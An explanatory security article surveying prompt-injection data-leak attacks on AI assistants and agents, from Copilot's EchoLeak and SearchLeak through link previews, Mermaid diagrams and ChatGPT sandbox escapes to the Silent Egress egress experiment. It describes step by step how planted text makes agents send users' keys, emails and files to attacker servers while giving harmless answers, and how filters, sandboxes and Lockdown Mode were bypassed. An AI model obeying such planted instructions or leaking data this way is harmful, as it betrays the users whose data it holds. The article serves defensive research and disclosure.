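In June 2026, Varonis, another security company, disclosed SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824), a flaw that people sometimes confuse with EchoLeak. Like EchoLeak, it affected Microsoft 365 Copilot and the attack ended with an image, but it started with a link. The link led to Copilot's search page on Microsoft's own domain, so the domain would not trigger tools that block suspicious addresses. The address contained a request that Copilot carried out as soon as the victim opened the page.

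According to Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026), Copilot would then search the victim's email and put what it found, such as the subject line of a message containing a security code, into an image address. Microsoft's page converted any dangerous notation in Copilot's answers into harmless text, but only after the answer was complete. Chat products display an answer while the model is still writing it, so the browser requested the image as soon as it appeared, sending the data before the page converted the notation.

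The Content Security Policy failed for much the same reason as before. It prevented the browser from contacting the attacker's server, but it allowed requests to a Microsoft service that would fetch a picture from any address it received. The policy has no effect on requests that a permitted server makes afterwards.

| | EchoLeak | SearchLeak |
|---|---|---|
| Made public | June 2025 | June 2026 |
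| Found by | Aim Labs | Varonis |
| Source of the instructions | An email in the victim's mailbox | The address of a link |
| What the victim did | Asked Copilot an ordinary question | Clicked the link |
| Why the image got through | The filter missed some notation | The page cleaned the answer too late |
| How data left Microsoft's domains | A permitted service forwarded the request | Another permitted service did the same |

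Microsoft's official entry, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), gives SearchLeak the highest severity label, "Critical", but a score of only 6.5 out of 10. The score reflects that a victim has to click and that the attack discloses data without changing or destroying any. It doesn't include what an attacker might do next, such as using a stolen security code to take over an account. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

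Varonis had used a similar link in an earlier attack on the consumer version of Copilot, which Taler (2026) describes in *Reprompt*. Both attacks began with a click on a genuine Microsoft link that delivered instructions to Copilot. SearchLeak then used an image to send data out. Removing image support would have blocked that last step, but Copilot would still have followed instructions in links.

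### Demonstrations and known harm

In all of these cases, researchers planted the instructions themselves and collected data from test accounts, invented customers or people who had agreed to take part. None of these reports describes a criminal stealing a real user's data. Microsoft told Fortune that EchoLeak had affected no customers, and Aim knew of none either. Microsoft's entry for SearchLeak lists it as not exploited.

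This is reassuring, but such a theft would be hard to detect. The victim may see only an ordinary answer, because the picture is invisible. When the browser contacts an attacker's server directly, the attacker has the clearest record of the request, and the company that runs the chatbot may have none. EchoLeak and SearchLeak both sent data through Microsoft's own services, so Microsoft had a better chance of noticing. It did not explain how it checked in either its statement to Fortune or its SearchLeak entry.

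Severity scores don't fill this gap, because they are estimates of what an attack could do, not of how often anyone has used it. A demonstration shows that a leak was possible under particular conditions, which may change. Rehberger's NotebookLM attack worked every time when he reported it, but less reliably when he tried again shortly before publication. Several of the people who found these flaws sell protection against the attacks they describe. Ravia's article, for example, ends with a recommendation for Aim's own product. This is a reason to be cautious about their claims of novelty and of how worried companies should be. There is less reason to doubt that the leaks existed, since Microsoft confirmed and fixed both Copilot flaws.

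### Whether image loading is a vulnerability

Companies don't always accept that an image leak is a security flaw, and their decision affects how they handle the report. Google told Checkmarx, in a reply about a related problem with links in Gemini, that when it files a vulnerability, the product team has to follow set procedures for monitoring and escalation. If a company doesn't classify a report as a vulnerability, the researcher may also get no reward.

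Checkmarx sent Microsoft a report about Copilot Chat on 15 October 2025. In Checkmarx's demonstration, the assistant read material that an attacker controlled and leaked a secret key from a programmer's computer through an image. Microsoft closed the report on 4 November without fixing the leak. It said that the attack needed several actions that users don't take by default, didn't work reliably in different environments, and triggered warnings. Microsoft also cited what it called Workplace Trust, the assumption that programmers review and trust the code they choose to run. It passed the report to its engineers so they could look for ways to make the behaviour clearer to users.

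Checkmarx replied that the attack is simple to prepare, since the assistant only has to rely on an online article or similar source that the attacker controls, but conceded that getting the assistant to read the article can be complicated. It also complained that companies tend to treat such leaks as a risk users have accepted. It recommended that companies block images in the renderer or adopt a strict Content Security Policy.

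Microsoft's points about extra steps and unreliable results are fair reasons to give the leak a lower severity, but weaker reasons to say there is no vulnerability. An attacker can publish one article, wait for many programmers to encounter it, and needs the attack to work on only a few of them. The argument from trust is incomplete, because a programmer who trusts the code in a project doesn't necessarily trust every web page the assistant might read while working on it.

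Google faced similar reports in November 2025, days after it released Antigravity, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. Antigravity grew out of Windsurf, an existing product whose code Google had licensed. Rehberger had reported an image leak to Windsurf in May. In Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*, he reports that the leak still worked in Antigravity, where a comment in a source file could make the agent read a file of passwords and send them out in an image address.

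According to *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* (Willison, 2025), another researcher who had reported the image leak said Google classified it as intended behaviour. *Indirect Prompt Injection in AI IDEs* (Deadbits, 2025) describes a different attack, in which a web page made the agent write a file. Google gave that report the same classification within a day, and its reply pointed to its published description of the image leak. The article disputes that the two attacks are the same, but acknowledges why Google might treat all such attacks as one underlying risk.

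Google acknowledged in its public list of known issues that planted text could lead the agent to leak a user's files through rendered Markdown, and said it was working on fixes. The label "intended behavior" meant mainly that further reports would earn no reward. This is a reasonable way to handle duplicates, but it doesn't explain why Google released the product with a leak that Windsurf had known about for six months. Rehberger guessed that the release had caught Google's security team off guard.

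Google had taken such leaks more seriously elsewhere. In 2023, it took 22 minutes to confirm that an image leak in its Vertex AI service was a security issue, according to Embrace The Red's *Google Cloud Vertex AI*. Its Gemini chatbot has a sanitizer that blocks images from outside addresses. Microsoft was also inconsistent. It treated an image leak in its office assistant as a critical vulnerability, but did not consider one in Copilot Chat a vulnerability. Both companies left more responsibility to users in their programming tools, perhaps because programmers expect their tools to read files, run commands and contact other computers.

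That approach depends on users recognising a dangerous action before they approve it. In *Faking the Pipeline* (June 2026), Odson and Morris showed that Antigravity still loaded remote images and could leak a secret key that way. The agent asked the user to approve creating a debugging image, but didn't show the command it would run or the server that would receive the key. The user agreed. Odson and Morris argue that displaying remote content is an outbound request and should get the same scrutiny as a command that opens a web address. They add that a permission prompt protects people only if it shows the actual command and destination instead of the agent's description of them.

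## Links, previews and later viewers

Like a vague permission prompt, an ordinary link can hide its destination. Blocking remote images therefore doesn't protect private data if the interface still displays links that carry it. Requiring a click protects less than it seems to, because some messaging apps request a linked page before anyone clicks, and images blocked in one program may load when the answer later appears in another.

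### Links whose labels hide the data

In late 2023, Amazon released a preview of Amazon Q for Business, a workplace assistant. Johann Rehberger found that instructions in an uploaded file could make the assistant write a link that appeared to lead to a sign-in page. The link's address contained a summary of the user's earlier messages, so clicking it would send that summary to the attacker's server.

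According to Embrace The Red's *AWS Fixes Data Exfiltration Attack Angle in Amazon Q for Business*, Rehberger reported the leak on 4 December 2023 and Amazon deployed a fix worldwide on 29 December. Amazon Q began replacing web addresses with a notice that it was not displaying them. Microsoft 365 Chat already did something similar, citing privacy. Willison (2024), in a post with the same title, understood the fix to mean that Amazon had stopped the assistant from producing links at all. Blocking all links is a thorough defence because nobody has to judge which ones are dangerous, but users lose the useful ones too.

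Slack AI had a similar leak in 2024. It answers questions about a company's messages on Slack, an office messaging service, by searching the user's private channels and all of the company's public ones, including those the user has never joined. *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* describes how PromptArmor, a security company, used this search to steal an API key, a secret code that gives a program access to a service, from a test user's private channel.

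The attacker needed an account in the same workspace, but not access to the private channel. They created a public channel with no other members and posted one message there. When the victim asked Slack AI for their own key, the search returned both the private message containing the key and the attacker's message. The answer looked like a loading error with a link to log in again, and the link's address contained the key.

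A user who hovered over the link could see the full address, but little else revealed the attack. Slack AI should have cited every message that contributed to the answer, yet it cited only the victim's own. The attacker's message wasn't on the first page of search results either. In a second demonstration, the victim asked about their manager's messages and received a link to the attacker's site with no private data in it. That time the citation did lead to the attacker's channel, so users could not predict whether citations would be correct.

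PromptArmor reported the flaw on 14 August 2024. Slack replied on 19 August that the evidence was insufficient and that it intended everyone in a workspace to be able to search public channels. That design explains how the attacker's message reached the model, but not why a key from a private channel ended up in the attacker's link. PromptArmor published its findings the next day, and Slack deployed a patch within hours.

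Slack (2024) announced the patch without explaining what it changed. The company said the attack was possible only under "very limited and specific circumstances" and that it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data. SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing* also stresses that the attacker had to be an insider and the victim had to click a link.

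PromptArmor expected the first of these limits to weaken. On 14 August, Slack AI had also begun to read uploaded files, so an employee might upload a PDF from outside the company without noticing the instructions hidden in it. PromptArmor finished its tests before that change and did not try this. SC Media asked Slack's owner, Salesforce, about the possibility but received no answer.

### Why a false alert in a summary is convincing

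A link can also do harm without carrying any private data. *ChatGPhish*, published on 29 May 2026 by Permiso, another security company, describes one such attack. Permiso's researchers added instructions to a GitHub project page, opened it in Firefox and used the browser's menu to have ChatGPT summarise it. ChatGPT described the project correctly, then added a false notice that a new device had joined the user's account, with a link to the researchers' site. The same thing happened with an ordinary web page on the researchers' server. Permiso doesn't blame Firefox, which only passes the page to ChatGPT.

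In one variation, the notice contained a QR code, which ChatGPT's interface loaded as an image. Someone who scans the code opens the attacker's site on their phone, where the computer's blocklist and password manager can't check the address. Another variation used an image to record when the user received the summary, along with their IP address and browser type. These details are enough to confirm that a particular target has read a particular page, although none of them come from the conversation.

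The notice is convincing partly because it appears in a summary the user asked for, after accurate text with the same formatting and tone. No label shows that it came from the web page. A warning about the user's account would look odd on a stranger's project page, but ChatGPT could plausibly know about the account. eWeek's *‘ChatGPhish’ Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures* (2026) describes the attack as exploiting users' trust in ChatGPT without compromising ChatGPT itself.

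Permiso's Andi Ahmeti says in TechNadu's *When Third-Party Content Appears Inside ChatGPT Responses, Trust Gets Transferred Unintentionally* that this is mainly a failure to separate trusted from untrusted content, not a fault in the model. An interface that marked text and links from the page as outside material would give readers a reason to doubt them. But the model writes the whole summary as one text, so the interface can't easily identify which sentences the page's author dictated. Permiso's demonstrations show that the notice appears, but they don't measure how many people would believe it.

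OpenAI's bug-reporting programme first marked Permiso's report as impossible to reproduce, then a more detailed version as not applicable, and finally classed it as a duplicate of an earlier report. Expert Insights asked OpenAI for comment but had received no response when it published *ChatGPT Can Be Tricked Into Delivering Phishing Links From Any Web Page* on 1 June 2026. Checking web addresses for private data would not stop the false notice, and OpenAI acknowledges that its link safeguards don't guarantee protection against sites that try to manipulate people.

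### How a preview removes the click

To make a link preview, a messaging app requests the linked page itself. When an AI agent takes part in the chat, this can leak data in four steps:

1. The agent reads material that contains planted instructions and writes a link with private data in its address.
2. The agent posts its message in the chat.
3. The messaging app finds the address and requests the page to make a preview.
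4. The server that receives the request records the address, including the private data.

Slack can request a link to build a preview even if the user never clicks it or reads the message. Slack calls this "unfurling", and its *Unfurling links in messages* describes it as the default treatment for links. In August 2024, Rehberger's *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, on Embrace The Red, warned developers who connect chatbots to Slack about this risk. Rehberger had posted a harmless link through a Slack app and found a request from Slack's link expander in his server's log. Because that request comes from Slack and not the user's browser, a Content Security Policy in the browser can't block it.

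In a post with the same title, Willison (2024) pointed out that the chat service Discord also previews links. He hadn't thought of this route before.

A developer can prevent the request by setting `unfurl_links` and `unfurl_media` to false when a Slack app posts a message. Users have less control. They can remove a preview, as Slack's *Share links and set preview preferences* explains, but by then Slack has contacted the server. They can also turn previews off in their preferences, but Slack offers this setting to people who would rather not see previews, so it may hide them without stopping the request. Slack doesn't expand any links in a message that contains more than five. A model would need these details to predict what its message will do.

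The problem became more pressing as people began to control AI agents through messaging apps. In February 2026, PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* reported that OpenClaw, a popular agent, was exposed to this leak by default when used through Telegram. PromptArmor also set up a public site where people could test whether their own combination of agent and app made unsafe previews. Apostol's *AI Agents Leak Data via Messaging App Link Previews* lists Slack, Discord and Microsoft Teams with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, among the affected platforms.

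Intelligibberish's *Link Previews Are Leaking Your Data to AI Agents Without a Click*, a second-hand account of the results, reports that OpenClaw leaked data in Telegram and Discord but not in WhatsApp or in one Signal setup. In Slack, a bot from the coding company Cursor leaked data, while the Claude app did not. If these results are right, whether data leaks depends on both the agent and the messaging app. The account also reports that Teams with Copilot Studio had the largest share of unsafe previews. That may reflect who took part, since volunteers chose what to test and reported which agent they had used.

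OpenClaw's users can turn off Telegram previews by setting `linkPreview` to false in the agent's configuration file. In June 2026, the *Telegram* page of OpenClaw's documentation still listed previews as on by default. PromptArmor wants messaging apps to let developers control previews, and it wants agent developers to use that control. It also suggests settings for individual chats, so people could keep previews in conversations with friends and turn them off where an agent writes the messages. Turning previews off by default would be safer, and those users would lose little more than a title and a small picture.

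### Answers that another program displays later

A developer may block a dangerous image in their own product and still leak the data through someone else's. PromptArmor's *OpenAI API Logs* shows this with a mock tool for bank employees who verify customers' identities. The tool gave an OpenAI model a customer's personal and financial details and material from the web, some of which contained planted instructions. The model wrote an image address that included the customer's details. A second model that checked the answers flagged this one, so the tool didn't display it.

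The leak happened when a developer opened the flagged conversation in OpenAI's log viewer to investigate. The viewer rendered the answer as Markdown and loaded the image, which sent the customer's details to the attacker's server. The check had worked as intended in the bank's tool, but it also gave the developer a reason to open the log.

A sanitizer, a Content Security Policy or a plain-text display also protects only the program that uses it, while the log keeps the model's original answer. PromptArmor gives the example of Perplexity, an AI search service, which removed an image from an answer and left a strangely empty reply. A user might give such a reply a thumbs-down, and a developer might then look it up in the log. PromptArmor presented this as a plausible way for data to leak and did not report that any Perplexity user's data had leaked.

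PromptArmor found the same unsafe rendering in the previews that OpenAI provides for testing new assistants, and in a starter app that developers can build on. Products built from that app could inherit the weakness. PromptArmor submitted its report on 17 November 2025 through Bugcrowd, which screens such reports for OpenAI. Bugcrowd closed it on 4 December as not applicable. OpenAI hadn't seen the report until PromptArmor published its article. OpenAI then confirmed the flaw, reopened the report on 22 January 2026 and said a fix was under way.

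Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent that carries out tasks across a user's Microsoft 365 files and messages, had a related problem. Microsoft says in its documentation that Cowork asks for permission before it sends an email or posts a message in Teams. According to PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, it didn't ask when the recipient was the user, and users couldn't change this. Even a message to oneself could reveal data to others, because Outlook and Teams could load outside images when the user opened it.

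In PromptArmor's demonstration, the user uploaded a *skill*, a file of instructions that teaches an agent how to do a task. Five of its 81 lines came from an attacker. When the user asked for a review of the week's work, Cowork collected download links for recent files and put them into image addresses in a Teams message to the user. Anyone with such a link can download the file without logging in, so the attacker gained access to whole documents even though an image address can hold only a limited amount of text.

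The attack succeeded in all five trials. Claude Opus 4.7, a more capable model, leaked more documents than the model Cowork chose automatically, because it searched more thoroughly for recent ones. Users could see in Cowork's record of its actions that it had posted a message in Teams, but not what the message contained. They could also schedule the weekly review to run by itself, and then nobody would be watching while the agent prepared the leak.

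Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, considers preventing this kind of theft the biggest challenge in designing agents. PromptArmor treated the problem as a risk in the product's design, not a single bug. Administrators can reduce the risk by limiting which files each employee can access. They can also block downloads from SharePoint, Microsoft's file storage for companies, but employees then can't print or sync the affected files or open them in Word and Excel.

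### Every program that displays the answer

The routes differ in how much chance the user has to intervene:

| Route | Who triggers the request | When | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link with a misleading label | The user, by clicking | After the answer appears, if at all | A link whose label hides what the address carries |
| Link preview | The messaging app | As soon as the agent posts its message | The agent's message, often after the data has left |
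| OpenAI's log viewer | A developer, by opening the log | During a later review | No answer, because the tool blocked it |
| Copilot Cowork | The user, by opening a message | When the user next reads Teams or Outlook | What looks like a routine message from their own assistant |

Advising users not to click on strange links helps only with the first route. In the log viewer case, the bank's customer may never have used the AI tool, and the developer triggers the leak while trying to investigate an attack. Copilot Cowork's user does have to open a message, but opening messages from one's own assistant is part of using the product.

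An output's effects therefore depend on every program that ever displays it, so testing an answer on the original chat page can't show whether it is safe to display elsewhere. Each new program has to treat stored answers as untrusted text. This is easy for a log viewer, which can show answers as plain text. A developer investigating a suspicious image needs to read its address, and plain text shows the address without contacting the image's server.

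## Code, web pages and diagrams that run when displayed

Showing an answer as plain text also keeps the interface from running any code in it. Many interfaces now run such code on purpose. If a user asks for a mortgage calculator, a chatbot can write a small web page, and the interface opens it next to the conversation with working buttons. A request for an image sends only what the model wrote into the address, but a script can also wait for the user to type something, read whatever the browser lets it read, and contact servers repeatedly. How much harm a script can do depends mostly on where the interface runs it.

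### What the renderer does with each format

ChatGPT can preview web pages, interactive components written with the React library, charts, diagrams and SVG images (text files of drawing instructions), according to OpenAI's *Working with writing blocks and code blocks in ChatGPT*. To preview a web page, the browser renders the model's HTML and runs the scripts in it. If a script runs unrestricted in the chat page itself, it can read the conversation and send requests to the company's servers as the logged-in user, as in cross-site scripting.

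In a diagram language, the model writes a description instead of a program. In Mermaid, the most common one in chat products, the line `User --> Computer` describes two boxes joined by an arrow, and a JavaScript library in the interface draws them. The model's text can normally do only what the library offers, which seems safer than running a program the model wrote. But if the library allows pictures inside the boxes or links attached to them, a diagram can cause the same requests as a Markdown image or link.

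Programmers often use AI agents in a *terminal*, a window that shows text and accepts typed commands. A terminal doesn't render HTML, but it acts on *control sequences*, runs of special characters that change the colour of text, move the cursor or clear part of the screen. In some terminals they can also change the window's title or copy text to the clipboard. Control sequences in a model's answer could overwrite a line that the user needed to read before approving a command, or put text on the clipboard for the user to paste later. The agent program can prevent this by removing control characters from the model's text before adding its own colours.

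### Scripts that run as the user

In late 2024, Johann Rehberger found that DeepSeek's chat page ran scripts from the model's answers. As a routine test, he asked for a list of the strings that security testers use to detect cross-site scripting. The page ran one of them as code instead of displaying it as text.

So far Rehberger had only attacked himself. To show what an outsider could do, he put instructions in a text file and uploaded it for DeepSeek to read. The model wrote a script, the page ran it, and the script read the token that kept him logged in. Anyone with that token could take over his account. According to Embrace The Red's *DeepSeek AI*, the script only displayed the token on his own screen, but it could easily have been extended to send the token to another server. Rehberger couldn't find a way to report security problems, so he used the app's contact form, and DeepSeek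 fixed the flaw a day later.

Encoding the model's answer would have prevented this, but developers still forget to do it. In July 2026, about twenty months after Rehberger's report, the security company Positive Security found the same flaw in its own bank's new chatbot, which could look up transactions and add payees. The chatbot's page ran a test script within two minutes of the first attempt. Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) describes how an outsider could deliver the script through invisible text in a PDF invoice or through the reference fields of two one-cent payments.

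With the payments, the customer would only have to ask the chatbot to list the month's transactions. The demonstration was a little less convincing because the researchers repeated some of the instructions in their own question. They were using a live bank account and didn't want to send it many suspicious payments. Their script retrieved only the user's email address, but it could have done much more because the page had no Content Security Policy. Only the bank's extra login checks would have hindered a theft. The bank at first thought that customers could use the flaw only against themselves. It fixed the problem two days after the report, and the page appeared to encode every answer afterwards.

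Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian attribute the weakness to the page rather than the model. The page is the right place to fix it, but the model makes this old weakness easier to exploit. Payment references can't contain the characters that HTML needs, so it would be very hard to use them to attack an ordinary page that lists transactions. The chatbot's model, however, could turn permitted text back into HTML. Checking input is therefore less effective when a model can rewrite the text afterwards.

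### Requests from inside a diagram

Two leaks through Mermaid diagrams became public in 2025. Both used the drawing library's ordinary features, so the attacker didn't need to run a script.

Cursor, an AI code editor, draws Mermaid diagrams in its chat panel. Rehberger found that these diagrams could include images from an outside server. He planted instructions in a comment in a source file. When a programmer asked Cursor to explain the file, the model added a diagram whose image address contained private data, and Cursor requested the image without a click. One demonstration leaked secret keys from a configuration file, and another leaked notes that Cursor had saved about the programmer. In some other image leaks, the user can see a suspiciously long address as the model writes it, but Embrace The Red's *Cursor IDE* points out that here the user sees only the finished diagram.

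Rehberger reported the leak on 30 June 2025, and the fix reached users on 29 July in version 1.3. The fix was incomplete. In October, MITRE's *Cursor* (2025), an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, recorded further ways to get an image into a diagram, which version 1.7 blocked. The entry rates the flaw 5.9 out of 10, or medium, with the attack rated as complicated but the possible loss of private data as high. It lists no known use by attackers.

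Microsoft 365 Copilot had a similar problem, but its diagrams leaked data through a link. Adam Logue, a security researcher, hid instructions in a spreadsheet and asked Copilot to summarise it. Copilot instead fetched the user's recent emails and drew a diagram that looked like a login button. The button's link contained the emails' contents, so clicking it sent them to the attacker's server. BeyondMachines' *Microsoft 365 Copilot vulnerability enables data theft through malicious Mermaid diagrams* (2025) adds that the diagram then turned into a frame showing whatever that server returned. Logue made it show a picture of Microsoft's real login screen. After a few seconds the frame disappeared from the chat, which removed some of the evidence.

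Microsoft had trouble reproducing the attack at first. By September 2025 it had fixed the leak by removing clickable links from Copilot's diagrams, according to Red Hot Cyber's *A serious bug in Microsoft 365 Copilot leads to data exfiltration* (2025). This was a good fix because flowcharts are still useful without links. Cursor's experience suggests why removing a whole feature can work better than filtering it. Mermaid has its own notation and runs as a second renderer inside the Markdown renderer, so a filter that detects images in Markdown may not detect the same image in a diagram.

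### How a sandbox contains a preview

Running a model's script isn't always a flaw in an interface, because preview panes are supposed to run scripts. Checkmarx's *CVE-2025-26210* covers a later catalogue entry about DeepSeek, whose chat could run scripts on a domain set aside for that purpose. The entry has a severity score of 8.8 out of 10 and a note that some outsiders consider the behaviour intended. Rehberger's discovery was serious because the script ran on the chat's own domain, where the login token was.

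A *sandbox* is meant to let the script run while keeping it away from anything valuable. In ChatGPT, it works roughly like this:

1. The chat page creates a *frame*, which is a page displayed inside another page, and loads the model's code there from a different web address.
2. The browser treats the frame as a separate website, so the code can't read or change the chat page around it.
3. For the same reason, the code can't use the login session or read the cookies and other data that the chat site has stored in the browser.
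4. The sandbox restricts which outside servers the code can contact.
5. If the code tries to contact a server that OpenAI doesn't know, ChatGPT asks the user for permission.

The separate frame protects the user's account, but it does less to protect the conversation, because the model writes the preview's code and can copy anything from its context window into it. If a user has mentioned a salary and then asks for a budget planner, the planner's page may include the salary. Text that the user pasted from a website may also have influenced the code. Only the limits on outside contact prevent the preview from sending what the user has said to a third party. OpenAI's *What is the canvas feature in ChatGPT* warns that a preview's communication can be as simple as loading an image or as dangerous as sending a third party what the user has told ChatGPT.

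In December 2024, Willison found that Python code in Canvas, ChatGPT's then-new panel for editing documents and code, could contact almost any server that accepted requests from other websites. Claude Artifacts, Anthropic's comparable feature, already restricted its code to a short list of destinations. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes how, by March 2026, Canvas and ChatGPT Apps ran in a sandbox that could detect unexpected communication and ask for consent.

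For enterprise accounts, OpenAI turns code execution in Canvas on by default and network access off. Blocking network access is safer, but some previews never finish loading because they need to download program libraries. This gives users and administrators a reason to turn network access on.

### Two ways out of ChatGPT's preview

In autumn 2026, two groups of researchers reported flaws in the component that displays ChatGPT's HTML previews. Parameter Labs found that an attacker could take over someone's account by sending them a link to a shared conversation. The attacker first created the conversation in their own account and published it with ChatGPT's normal sharing feature (Goyal, 2026, *Do the Math*). When a signed-in user opened it, the attacker's script ran as part of chatgpt.com and could list the user's conversations, read a private one and send its contents to an outside server.

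The most reliable version required the user to click the Preview button once. In a later version the preview opened by itself, and the researchers got this to work three times in a separate account.

The frame prevented the code inside it from directly accessing the chat page, but browsers allow frames to pass messages to each other. A component that ChatGPT used for mathematical graphs accepted messages without checking who had sent them, and put their contents into the main page. ChatGPT's Content Security Policy should still have blocked the attacker's script, but it allowed scripts from an outside site that would return code supplied by the attacker.

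The attacker's own ChatGPT session produced the code and the victim's browser ran it later, so even a model that never followed planted instructions would not have protected the victim. The attack needed both the preview and the graph, because without a graph nothing in the main page would have received the messages. Testing each feature separately might therefore have found nothing wrong.

OpenAI gave the report its most severe rating, fixed the flaw on 26 October 2026, and paid a $5,000 reward. In *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts*, Willison (2026) called the reward a bit cheap for such a serious flaw.

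Check Point, another security company, had found a different flaw, which OpenAI fixed on 18 September. It affected Lockdown Mode, an optional setting meant to limit the outbound requests a successful prompt injection could use. According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026), the preview's sandbox handled pop-up windows less strictly than other content, so a page could open a pop-up that the sandbox did not restrict. A malicious prompt, a customised version of ChatGPT or a shared chat could deliver the page. In the desktop app, data could leak without the user clicking anything. The attacker also controlled the pop-up's content and could have used it to offer a fake ChatGPT update.

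Check Point told The Hacker News that the two flaws were separate. Parameter's attack got past the part of the sandbox that protects the account, so the script could act as the user, while Check Point's got past the part that limits outside contact. Users who turned on Lockdown Mode had given up features to get that limit, but an unrelated detail of how the app handled windows undid it. Check Point concluded that *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment*, which TechRadar used as its headline. That conclusion applies equally to Parameter's attack.

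### Code that runs on a server instead

Previews are easy to confuse with code-execution tools because both run programs written by a model. A preview runs in the user's browser so the user can see or use the result. A code-execution tool, such as the one ChatGPT uses to analyse a spreadsheet, runs the program in a *container*, a closed-off environment on the company's servers, and returns the output to the model. The programming language doesn't distinguish them, since ChatGPT's analysis tool runs Python in a container and the Execute button in Canvas runs it in the browser.

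A script in the container can't take over the user's session as Rehberger's could, because the container isn't logged in to the user's account through a browser. But the container may hold the user's uploaded files, and its own network connections need to be controlled. When Willison tested ChatGPT's container, it could install software packages through a special intermediary but couldn't otherwise send requests to the internet. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) showed that conversation data could still leave the data-analysis container through an overlooked channel. OpenAI finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026.

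A tool call leaves a record on the company's servers, but requests made by a preview, like image requests, may not unless the sandbox reports them to the company.

### Whether models should answer in HTML

Despite these risks, some developers want models to write more HTML. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, argued for this in a 2026 essay, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of HTML*. He wrote that models used to have a good reason to write Markdown, because it takes fewer tokens, but that tokens are no longer the main constraint. A model that writes HTML can control the layout and include drawings, coloured code and interactive explanations, instead of depending on each app to format its Markdown.

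In *HTML Output for AI Agents*, Bob (2026) summarises the essay and partly disagrees with it. Bob is an AI agent that runs on a program called gptme, both in terminals and in a web interface. The web interface could already display HTML in a sandboxed frame, with one tab for the code and another for the result, but the agent's instructions didn't mention this. Bob therefore formatted everything for a terminal, where raw HTML would be useless. Bob proposes a short addition to the instructions saying which interface the model is writing for. Bob would keep Markdown for ordinary prose and use HTML for dashboards, data tables and diagrams.

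That division is sensible for readers and also limits the risk. A renderer that loads images already gives the model a large effective action space. One that runs scripts adds every program the model can write, including programs whose behavior depends on what the user types or how a server responds. People can't judge several hundred lines of script by reading them, as they could in principle with an image address, and most users of a mortgage calculator will never open the tab that shows its code.

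Much of what Shihipar wants doesn't need all of this power. Layout, colour and drawings don't need scripts, and many interactive pages need scripts but not network access. In the sales example, the model could write a page with last year's figures for every region and buttons to switch between them. Since the page would already contain all the data, the chart would work with outside requests blocked and, unlike the original image, wouldn't reveal to a chart server which region the user was interested in. For answers like this one, HTML in a properly closed sandbox can be more private than Markdown with images.

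The remaining risk comes from the interface's own complexity. Parameter's attack combined a graph component with a preview pane, and each new kind of output that a chat page supports adds a component that might interact badly with the rest. Ten components form 45 pairs, and twenty form 190. A company that adds formats faster than it can test the combinations will probably have more such flaws, however good each sandbox is. It makes sense to support rich output where people use it, keep its network access off unless a particular page needs it, and load as little outside code as possible into the page that holds the user's login.

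## What tests that read only the text miss

In most safety tests of language models, a person or another model grades the final answer for problems such as abusive language or help with a crime. A system can pass these tests while leaking private data, because the data leaves in a network request that the grader never sees. To catch the leak before release, developers have to record which requests went out, which servers received them and what they contained.

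A grader who reads only the words on the screen will approve a summary that contains an invisible image with the user's salary in its URL. A grader who reads the raw text might notice the salary, but couldn't tell whether the interface loaded the image. An agent with tools can leave even less evidence in its answer, because it may send the salary in a tool call before it starts writing.

Many tests also bypass the interface and reach the model through its API, the connection that other programs use, which returns raw text. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) compared the two routes for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and found that accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. They reduced the answers from the chat pages to plain text before grading them, which makes sense for comparing accuracy but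 would remove the evidence that a test for leaks needs.

### The Silent Egress experiment

In *Silent Egress*, Lan and colleagues at eBay compared an agent's answers with its *egress*, the traffic it sent to outside servers. The agent ran on a local computer and used a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model. It automatically fetched any web page the user mentioned and added the text to its context window, which already held private data such as a secret key. It also had a tool for sending web requests. The user always sent the same request to summarise the page.

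The researchers planted instructions in the page's title, its description, its body or the text of a link. The agent reached the page directly or through redirects, and the instructions told it to send the private data all at once or in pieces. With 30 runs of each combination, this made 4 × 2 × 2 × 30 = 480 runs. The main measure was:

`P(egress) = runs in which the attacker's server received a request / all runs`

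The server received a request in 423 runs, or 88%. In 95% of those runs the final answer was harmless, so checking only the answers would have missed nearly every successful attack. In 120 further runs with ordinary pages, the agent never contacted the server, which shows that the planted text caused the requests. The high share of harmless answers is not very surprising, because the planted text told the agent to send a request and gave it no reason to mention doing so.

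The server's log also showed whether private data had arrived, not just whether a request had. When the instructions were to send a single request, the server received one in 238 of 240 runs and received private data in about 232. Splitting the data across several requests weakened simple checks that inspect one request at a time, but also made the attack less reliable.

### Warning the model or blocking the request

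Lan and colleagues then tested defences, 30 times each, against a version of the attack that had worked every time. Some defences added instructions for the model, while others made the surrounding software refuse certain requests.

| Defence | Runs in which the agent tried to send data | Runs in which a request got out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 |
| Instruction to ignore commands in web pages | 20 | 20 |
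| Labels marking web content as untrusted | 30 | 30 |
| Instruction and labels together | 17 | 17 |
| List of permitted domains | 30 | 0 |
| Filter for suspicious addresses | 25 | 0 |
| Filter for words such as "password" | 7 | 0 |
| Filter for random-looking text, such as keys | 0 | 0 |

The labels alone made no difference, and the gap between 20 and 17 runs is small enough to be due to chance. The list of permitted domains blocked every request, even though the agent was just as easy to fool as before. Counting attempts would have made this defence look useless, and checking only the answers would probably have shown no change either.

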